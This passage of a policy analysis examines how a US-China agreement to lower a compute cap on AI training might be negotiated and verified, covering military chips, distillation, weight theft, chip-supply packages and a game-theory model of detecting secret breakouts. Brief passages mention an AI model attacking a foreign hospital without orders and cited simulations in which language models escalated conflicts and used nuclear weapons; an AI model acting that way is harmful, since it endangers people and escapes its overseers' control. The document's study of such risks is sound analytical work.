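It is less clear that China would ask for strict limits on American drones. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that it called unacceptable. The characteristics it listed included killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely affect China's own drone programs. If Beijing later demanded strict limits on American drones in exchange for a lower compute cap, Washington could fairly ask why it had not sought them earlier.

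### Military data centers

Even if negotiators left drones and cyber weapons aside, they would still have to decide whether the cap applied to military computers. Governments usually exempt their armed forces from rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

Exempting military sites would create a large loophole. The table below shows how many H100s a military site would need to complete a training run at the cap, if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

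| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in a month | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 950 | about 80 |
| 10²³ FLOP | about 95 | about 8 |
| 10²² FLOP | about 10 | about 1 |

Any exemption big enough to be useful to an army would also let the army train a forbidden model. A quota for exempt military chips would not solve this for long, because the quota would have to shrink along with the cap. If negotiators allowed each side 80 uninspected chips under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to reduce this to 8 when they lowered the cap to 10²³ FLOP. Generals who had accepted the original quota would have good reason to resist the reduction.

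The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar problem. Its standard safeguards agreement lets a state remove nuclear material from inspection for military uses that the Nonproliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as fueling submarines. No state has used this clause yet, but Australia and Brazil both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines and have been negotiating with the agency about what it may check.

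Including military sites in a cap would mean letting foreign inspectors into some of the most secret buildings in each country. Countries have agreed to inspections of military sites before. Russian and American inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a party to request an inspection at any site, including military ones. No party has ever made such a request, and the host may cover sensitive equipment before an inspection.

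Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than inspectors of a compute cap would have, because they were looking for physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz note that INF Treaty inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The measurements did not reveal how the warhead worked. An H100 analyzing radar data looks the same as one training a forbidden model, and an inspector who examined the computation closely enough to tell them apart might learn what the radar had detected.

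Checking the cables between chips might be a partial solution. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a finished model can often run on a few. Armed forces could keep their chips in small groups with no fast connections between the groups, and inspectors could verify the wiring without seeing any data, though they would still learn roughly how many chips the site had. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, so the permitted groups would have to become smaller or slower over time.

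A state with few military data centers would accept inspection more easily than one that depended heavily on them. The scope of inspections could therefore become a separate bargaining issue. B could demand access to A's military sites, knowing that A would refuse, and then blame A for the failure to lower the cap.

### Limiting only military compute

Fujimoto and Benz propose reversing the usual military exemption by limiting only military AI. They acknowledge that limits on general-purpose AI are contentious because of their effects on innovation, privacy and economic competition. Limits on military AI alone might be easier to agree on and would not restrict civilian development.

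Their argument depends on the hypothesis that compute correlates more closely with risk in military systems than in AI generally. They suggest testing this by measuring how more compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the hypothesis held, states could build a shared system to monitor military compute, with safeguards against tampering.

The hypothesis seems doubtful for drones, whose effect depends heavily on numbers, range and explosives. It is more plausible for strategic planning, where larger models have generally been more capable. But more capable models are not necessarily more dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which all five language models tested escalated conflicts and occasionally used nuclear weapons. In simulations with 12 later models, Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not prevent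 catastrophic choices. Much newer models may choose more carefully, in which case a low cap could leave armies relying on worse advice.

The boundary between civilian and military compute is a bigger problem. A company could train a model for civilian customers without any compute limit, and the army could then buy it. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit companies too, which would bring back the general cap that Fujimoto and Benz were trying to avoid. A military-only limit would also favor the country with the stronger commercial AI industry, so China would have little reason to accept it while American companies led.

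Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that limits on military AI would be hard to verify. They compare military AI with biological weapons, for which governments have failed to agree on formal inspections after decades of trying. In both fields, private companies are involved, research skills have spread widely, and the same work has peaceful and military uses. They expect AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly. For the near term, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which states explain what they are doing without agreeing to limits.

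### AI-directed cyberattacks on the agenda

Washington has been more willing to discuss cyberattacks than limits on weapons. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that the US government wanted to work with China to monitor attacks directed by AI. One idea was to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. Several security incidents involving AI models that summer had made the subject more urgent.

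The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September began as an American proposal for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent also expected the governments to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel could be valuable if a model attacked a foreign hospital or power company without anyone's orders, because the victim's government would need to know quickly whether it faced an accident or an act of war. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that such a system does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognize that both are vulnerable.

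A hotline between the American and Chinese governments would only work if officials answered it. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the governments have no shared criteria for when to report an incident or how to respond. One side could stay silent about a problem it considered minor while the other prepared to retaliate.

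The channel also does not address deliberate attacks, since a government that used AI to break into foreign networks would not report itself. So far, both governments see cyberattacks as an agenda item of common interest. Neither appears to have offered or demanded restraint in cyberattacks in return for limits on compute.

Bessent came close to giving a reason for such a demand in his November interview. He said that the best defense against the dangerous Chinese models attackers were using was for American companies to keep their lead. If that is right, a cap that narrowed the lead would weaken America's defenses, and Washington could reasonably ask China to restrain its hackers before accepting one. Bessent did not draw that conclusion, and his remark supports rejecting any cap equally well.

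A condition about cyberattacks would be easy to abuse. Cyberattacks are harder to verify than missile counts, because investigators may need months to trace an intrusion and the accused government will usually deny responsibility. A state that wanted to avoid a lower cap could nearly always point to a recent attack, and nobody could prove that this was a pretext.

### Distillation and stolen weights

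The leader in AI has another reason to link a cap to other issues, because a follower can benefit from the leader's training runs without matching its compute.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

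6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

If its developer then collected 10 million answers from a stronger model, each 2,000 tokens long, training on these 20 billion tokens would take about 4.4×10²¹ FLOP, or 1/740 of the compute used in the original run. That is less than half the level at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring. The developer would still need a good model to start with, and training on the answers rarely transfers all of the stronger model's abilities.

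Someone who steals a model's weights, the values of its parameters, gets the whole model at once and then needs only enough chips to run it. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, has 671 billion parameters, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each.

A cap could make both methods more worrying for the leader. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead, the follower closes half the gap every six months by distillation, and the leader gains 4 points in the same period if nothing limits it.

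| | Now | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage without a cap | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader's advantage if a cap stops its progress | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without a cap, the leader can tolerate distillation because its own AI keeps improving, but under a cap it loses nearly all of its lead in a year and a half. Distillation is therefore substantively linked to a cap for a government that regards that lead as essential to its security.

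Models trained before the agreement would be especially sensitive. If the United States held models trained with a hundred times the compute allowed under the new limit, China could not legally train equivalent ones. Theft and distillation would be its main ways to catch up, and each reduction in the cap would make the older models harder to replace. Once both sides relied on models trained under the same low cap, they would have less reason to steal each other's weights. Algorithms would then be more useful to steal, because they let a state get more from the same permitted compute.

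On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

The accusation came about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, where Asia Times (2026) had expected the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. Linkage would mean trading concessions on one for concessions on the other, and neither government appears to have offered that. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that future meetings might take up distillation and the use of AI as a weapon once the two sides had built more trust.

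American companies can also reduce distillation without Beijing's consent. They can block suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning, or keep their strongest models for internal use. Keeping models internal would cost them a lot of revenue, but the option makes Washington less dependent on a Chinese promise than it may claim in negotiations. Better security could also make weights harder to steal, although defending a company against a determined intelligence agency is extremely difficult.

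Chinese companies distill American models partly because export controls keep them from buying enough chips to train equally strong ones. If the United States demanded an end to distillation along with a lower cap, China could ask for chips in return, which would bring export controls back into the negotiation.

### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

An American threat has led to a Chinese promise about stolen technology before. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from cyberattacks. In late August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

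On September 25 the presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also established regular ministerial talks and a hotline. Obama did not impose the threatened sanctions.

The promise's effect is disputed. The security company CrowdStrike said hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the very next day. FireEye, another security company, reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American legal action had all contributed. The United States had indicted five Chinese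 military officers for hacking in May 2014.

Some of the apparent decline may also reflect a move from military hackers to more careful intelligence officers, whose intrusions companies were less likely to notice. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

China's promise is a useful precedent for how a threat can work. China had reason to expect sanctions if it refused and relief if it agreed, and Washington would need the same combination if it used chip controls to obtain a compute cap. But the relief was temporary. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of technology theft, and Chinese officials who remember this may expect less from a similar bargain now.

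The 2015 wording would cover the current dispute poorly. It concerned theft for commercial advantage and did not mention spying for national security. Earlier that year, American officials had blamed China for stealing more than 21 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management, and the promise did not forbid a repeat. A frontier model has both commercial and military value, so a government caught stealing its weights could claim it did so for national defense. Distillation fits the wording even less well, because the developer doing it may simply be a customer who breaks the terms of service.

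A new promise attached to a compute cap would therefore have to explicitly cover weights, algorithms and the use of model outputs for training, and include some way to detect violations. Companies can sometimes spot distillation from patterns in the questions they receive, but a state could keep a stolen model undetected on a secret military network for years. Washington would then be accepting a lower cap partly in return for a promise it could not check.

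## Package designs for a compute cap

Negotiators can combine their commitments so that less depends on any one promise, such as a promise not to steal models. Governments have used versions of the designs below in naval treaties, nuclear treaties and the trade truce, but never for compute.

### A cap and a chip supply, agreed together

The United States and China could sign one agreement that lowers the compute cap and another that guarantees China a supply of chips. Both would enter into force on the same day, as the two agreements of 1972 did. The guarantee would address the complaint that China has too few chips to run the models it is allowed to keep. The United States could no longer cut off the supply without also releasing China from the cap. In return, it would get the lower cap and inspectors in Chinese data centers.

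A state can abandon a cap overnight and keep the chips it has already received. Suppose the United States promises China 400,000 H100s. If it ships them all at once, China can leave the next day with the full amount. Shipping 25,000 every three months for four years, each time after a clean inspection, would limit China to 100,000 if it left after a year. Installments also protect China, which can stop complying if the shipments stop, but they create 16 occasions for a dispute.

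How the chips are connected also matters. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. These groups, like the small ones that armed forces might keep, could run finished models but would be poorly suited to a large training run. They would give China much of the compute its economy needs but be less useful for a breakout. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had rewired them.

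### A narrow first limit

Governments could also set the disputes aside and ban only training runs larger than any so far, with inspections at the few data centers capable of them. Gorbachev rescued the agreement on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 by setting a dispute aside in this way. Both sides would gain working inspections and agreed counting rules without giving up much. The disputes would probably return at the first reduction, as missile defense did after New START, and neither side would have much to trade, since the first limit would have restricted them so little.

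Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path of this kind, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend. It begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. The two governments would then exchange confidential information about their data centers and give notice of large training runs, and only after that would they negotiate limits. Putting the cyber pledge first keeps it from becoming a condition of the cap, but an attack that broke the pledge could still end the talks.

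Even a narrow agreement should probably include a full declaration of each side's AI chips, although this is a difficult item. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements and found that detecting hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable as the limit falls. If tracking new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. A high initial limit would not require a thorough search, but a lower limit later would, and by then a small cluster hidden at the start might be impossible to find.

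### Counting military compute

New START counted conventional warheads on long-range missiles as if they were nuclear. A compute agreement could similarly count military chips under a national ceiling, whatever the armed forces used them for. This would settle whether to exempt military chips without anyone having to decide which military uses are dangerous. It would favor the state with fewer military chips. If each side could have 100,000 H100s, a state with 30,000 in military data centers would have 70,000 left for all other uses, while a state with 10,000 would have 90,000.

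Counting every uninspected military chip toward the ceiling would not enforce a cap on training runs, because those chips could still complete a forbidden run. The agreement would still need some check on what the chips do. Counting would also give each government a new reason to hide military chips, because each one it declared would leave room for one fewer civilian chip.

### Compensation and shared benefits

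A state could accept a lower cap in return for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. But compensation will probably last longest if it reduces the harm the cap itself does, as the 1922 freeze on Pacific bases did for Japan. A state that gives up training large models loses their benefits, so the closest substitute is access to models that someone else is allowed to train.

The draft treaty would allow exemptions from the cap for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The parties could agree that any model trained under an exemption must be available to both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes benefit-sharing and military limits among the rules that states might verify. It points out that much of the work is the same for any rule, because inspectors first have to establish which models, data and code a developer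 used. Inspectors who approved an exempt medical model could therefore also confirm that the other side had received the same one.

The state with fewer chips would gain most from sharing, but it would depend on its rival for updates. The methods may also fail when the parties need them most, because Baker and colleagues designed them for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs less than that. Many of the devices do not exist yet or need much more testing, although interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner.

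### Chips in exchange for oversight

A package can use chips as the compensation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would develop the safeguards and monitor compliance. If a country fell out of compliance, its supply would stop until it complied again.

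Belfield modeled the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the importing state gets | Nuclear material and technology for peaceful use | Large quantities of advanced AI chips |
| What it accepts | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | Rules on frontier training, chip tracking and monitoring |
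| What the leading states promise | To negotiate toward disarmament | To regulate their own frontier training |

The threat to stop supplies could work better for chips than for nuclear technology. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. They also have fewer manufacturers. Belfield counts 6 to 59 for each item that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

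The leading states promise less under Belfield's plan than under the NPT, because they would regulate their training without having to reduce it. States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Belfield expects similar complaints of unfairness about chips, perhaps from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A falling compute cap could add a promise to reduce training, with the United States accepting lower limits on its own training while importers accept oversight.

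The main attraction for China would be a published list of what it must do to get chips, which Washington has never offered. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries and would let American companies sell more. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An agreement among allies alone would look to Beijing much like the existing export controls.

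Smuggling would also matter far more under a low cap than in Belfield's plan, which assumes that governments scrutinize training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield judged smuggling to be relatively small in 2024, while Scher and colleagues estimated the number of H100s smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million. At 40% of rated speed, 100,000 H100s could complete about one run of 10²⁶ FLOP a month, or about 100 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

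### Freezing trade measures

Washington and Beijing could promise not to add export controls on chips, chipmaking equipment or minerals while they negotiate a reduction, perhaps for two years. That promise would go further than the trade truce, which has suspended some measures but did not prevent the American rule on remote access. It would also remove the incentive to impose new controls simply to trade them away.

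The government that tightened its controls last gains most from a freeze. If a freeze had begun in December 2026, the United States would have kept its new rule while China's largest set of rare-earth controls remained suspended, so Beijing would surely ask for an earlier starting point. A government that expected a freeze would also hurry to impose new measures first. A baseline date earlier than the announcement of talks would help with both problems. Negotiators would still have to decide whether closing a loophole counts as a new control, because most tightening of existing rules can be described as closing a loophole.

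### Named reasons to leave

The United States in 1972 and Russia in 2010 each declared unilaterally what might lead them to withdraw from a treaty. A compute agreement could instead list such events in its text. For example, it might give China the right to withdraw if the United States cut agreed chip shipments by more than half. The United States could still tighten export controls, but it would know in advance that cuts of that size would allow China to leave. China would gain some protection without having to secure a permanent limit on the controls.

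A government that wants to leave the agreement could also provoke or allege one of the listed events, and a dispute over shipments could end the whole cap. A milder clause would let the injured party skip the next reduction while the current cap stayed in force. This would still put pressure on the other side, because better algorithms make an unchanged cap less restrictive every year.

Under Article XV of the draft treaty, a state may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and either hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a historical precedent for a withdrawal clause this demanding. The clause would discourage states from building up their chip industries as members and then leaving. It would also deny members the kind of reassurance that Russia drew from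 its right to leave New START. A government that planned to race would be unlikely to give a year's notice, so the clause would mostly constrain governments that obeyed it.

### How the parts of the draft treaty fit together

Scher and colleagues expect that, in practice, several separate agreements would cover the contents of their draft. But some parts would be hard to separate because each closes a gap that another leaves.

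The cap on training runs works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Article V gives each party 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and requires an updated inventory every 90 days. The factory monitoring in Article VI keeps new chips from going missing. Because better algorithms could still make small clusters dangerous, Article VIII restricts research that would make training much more efficient or allow it to be spread across hidden sites. It also restricts research on better AI chips and how to manufacture them.

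Under the supply rules, the technical body would normally approve chip sales between parties, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

China might find these terms too similar to the US export controls it already faces. Article VI does not require the United States to license chip sales that the technical body approves, and it gives the United States a veto over the machines China wants most. The research limits could also keep Chinese chipmakers behind, since the draft does not specify whether reproducing a technique TSMC already uses would count as a forbidden advance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but it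 might keep its advantage in chipmaking.

But China would get the same veto. A Dutch machine bound for a factory in Arizona would need China's consent as long as the Netherlands and the United States were both parties. The United States and China could approve machines in matched pairs, or block each other's and slow the growth of chip production everywhere. Either outcome would be much more equal than the present export controls.

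The draft does not exempt military data centers. Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, and chips that the technical body cannot verify must stay switched off. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites could seem unfair. Washington and Beijing would probably each suspect the other of using the lighter rules to hide something.

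A suspicious government could request an inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own sites. Both would keep their own intelligence operations, and Article XII would allow sabotage or even military strikes as a last resort against a state developing superintelligence. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Allowing sabotage is hard to reconcile with the earlier pledge on cyberattacks, since an attack on a data center's electricity supply could also be an attack on the power grid.

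### What a year of bargaining costs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to estimate the harm from delay. It models two rivals that have paused frontier AI development. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted on the first day. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. The time available to discover the cheating and respond, w, therefore shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the gap between the two sides' AI models stays the same.

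Inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, which gives them a probability of 1 − e^(−mw) of finding it in time. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheater that is caught ends up in the race. A country therefore complies only if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

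| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Gain over racing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

In the example, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperating becomes safer and the date moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the matched safety research, moves it to month 31.8. The example ends at that month because the planned 36-month pause would then finish before a secret program could catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

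If negotiators spent the first year of the pause arguing about minerals and military AI, deterring a breakout would then take about 40% more monitoring than at the beginning. Each country's net gain would fall by more than half, and only about seven months of supportable cooperation would remain. Adding an issue can still be worthwhile if it extends cooperation by more than the time needed to negotiate it. Matched safety research adds 6.6 months in this example, so it would justify a delay of up to about that long. A tariff cut would lengthen cooperation only if it made cooperating more valuable or cheating less tempting, although the parties might need it to reach any agreement at all.

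Negotiating before the pause would keep this clock from starting, but both sides would continue developing AI as fast as they could during the talks. In the scenario behind the model, full-speed development takes only 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The dates are given to a tenth of a month but are much less certain than that. Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations, took the growth of compute as given and did not model renegotiation. If a country needs two months to restart after discovering a breakout, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9, so the year of bargaining would be too long. If the leader can also cheat faster as its compute grows, the date could be month 12.4. The minimum monitoring at the start has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, which a nervous government would probably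 consider far too low. The model describes a complete pause, so it is only a rough guide to a cap that falls in steps.

Still, compensating China with chips creates a problem in the model. A follower that has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind and relies on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement is then possible at Gan's standard monitoring cost, but one is possible at half that cost. A package that gives China more chips should therefore also lower the cost of monitoring. Limits on chip production would also help, because the time to respond shrinks only while compute is growing.

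### One package through three reductions

The following package is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. The first agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, requires a full declaration of AI chips and freezes new trade measures. Each later reduction sets the cap at a tenth of its previous level.

| | Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed for a one-month run | Likely new demand | Clause that answers it |
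|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reduction | 10²⁵ | about 9,500 | China wants more chips to run its models | Quarterly shipments of chips with slow outside connections |
| Second reduction | 10²⁴ | about 950 | Each side wants to check the other's military sites | Military chips count under a national ceiling, and inspectors check their wiring |
| Third reduction | 10²³ | about 95 | China wants chipmaking machines | Limits on each side's capacity to make memory for AI chips |

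At the first reduction, China could complain that the United States would still have far more chips for running existing models. Shipments of such chips to inspected sites would address this complaint, and each shipment would depend on a clean inspection. If the United States stopped the shipments, China could skip the next reduction but would have to keep to the current cap.

By the second reduction, even a fairly small military site could break the cap. The two governments might accept a count of the chips and a check of the wiring, since neither inspection would reveal what the chips were computing. The United States might also demand an end to distillation at this point. In return, the package could give China access to models trained under exemptions, but it would still lack a reliable way to detect secret distillation.

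The third reduction raises the question of who could rebuild faster if the agreement collapsed. In the earlier breakout example, with a ceiling of 0.5 units each, selling China enough machines to triple what it could add in a year would cut the American advantage from 3:1 to 1.3:1. Halving what the United States could add, from 4 units to 2, would cut the advantage to about 1.7:1. Washington might prefer to halve what it could add, since China would keep any machines it had bought even after a collapse.

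A limit on the number of AI chips made each year would not be enough, because factories could switch from phone processors to AI processors if the agreement collapsed. High-bandwidth memory is a better target because it has few other uses. South Korea would want compensation for limits on its memory plants, so by the third reduction the package would involve more than two governments.

The timing of a reduction matters as much as the package's terms. If better algorithms triple each year what developers can do with the same compute, a tenfold reduction after one year cuts the effective compute permitted for training by 70%. If bargaining delays that reduction by another year, the effective cut is only 10%.

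### Hostages and breaches

A broad package gives each government more opportunities to withhold cooperation on one issue to win concessions on another. China could refuse the next reduction to get lower tariffs, or the United States could withhold chips to get better terms for its farmers. A broad package can also be fragile. If it contains five commitments, each with an independent 95% chance of surviving any given year, and a breach of one ends them all, the package has a 28% chance of lasting five years, compared with 77% for a cap alone.

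But the parties may never accept a cap alone. In the invented bargain between A and B, B refused the lower cap until A added chip sales. Suppose the parties have a 20% chance of agreeing to a cap alone and a 60% chance of agreeing to the package.

| | Chance of agreement | Chance the cap then lasts five years | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 20% | 77% | 15% |
| Package in which any breach ends everything | 60% | 28% | 17% |
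| Package in which only the chip supply can bring down the cap | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The broad package does only slightly better than the cap alone if any breach ends the whole package, but much better if a dispute over tariffs or minerals suspends only the matching concession. Negotiators can therefore include many issues to win acceptance while letting disputes over very few of them end the cap.

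The calculation leaves out that linkage may make each commitment safer, because a cheater has more to lose. That effect would have to raise each commitment's annual chance of survival from 95% to about 99% for the fragile package to last as well as the cap alone. Separating the issues weakens the effect, since a government that cheated on the cap could still expect its tariff cuts and minerals. The agreement could link the issues in one direction only, so that a breach of the cap suspends the other concessions but a breach of those leaves the cap in place. The United States and China might well disagree about that rule, because the government that cares more about the cap would benefit most from it.
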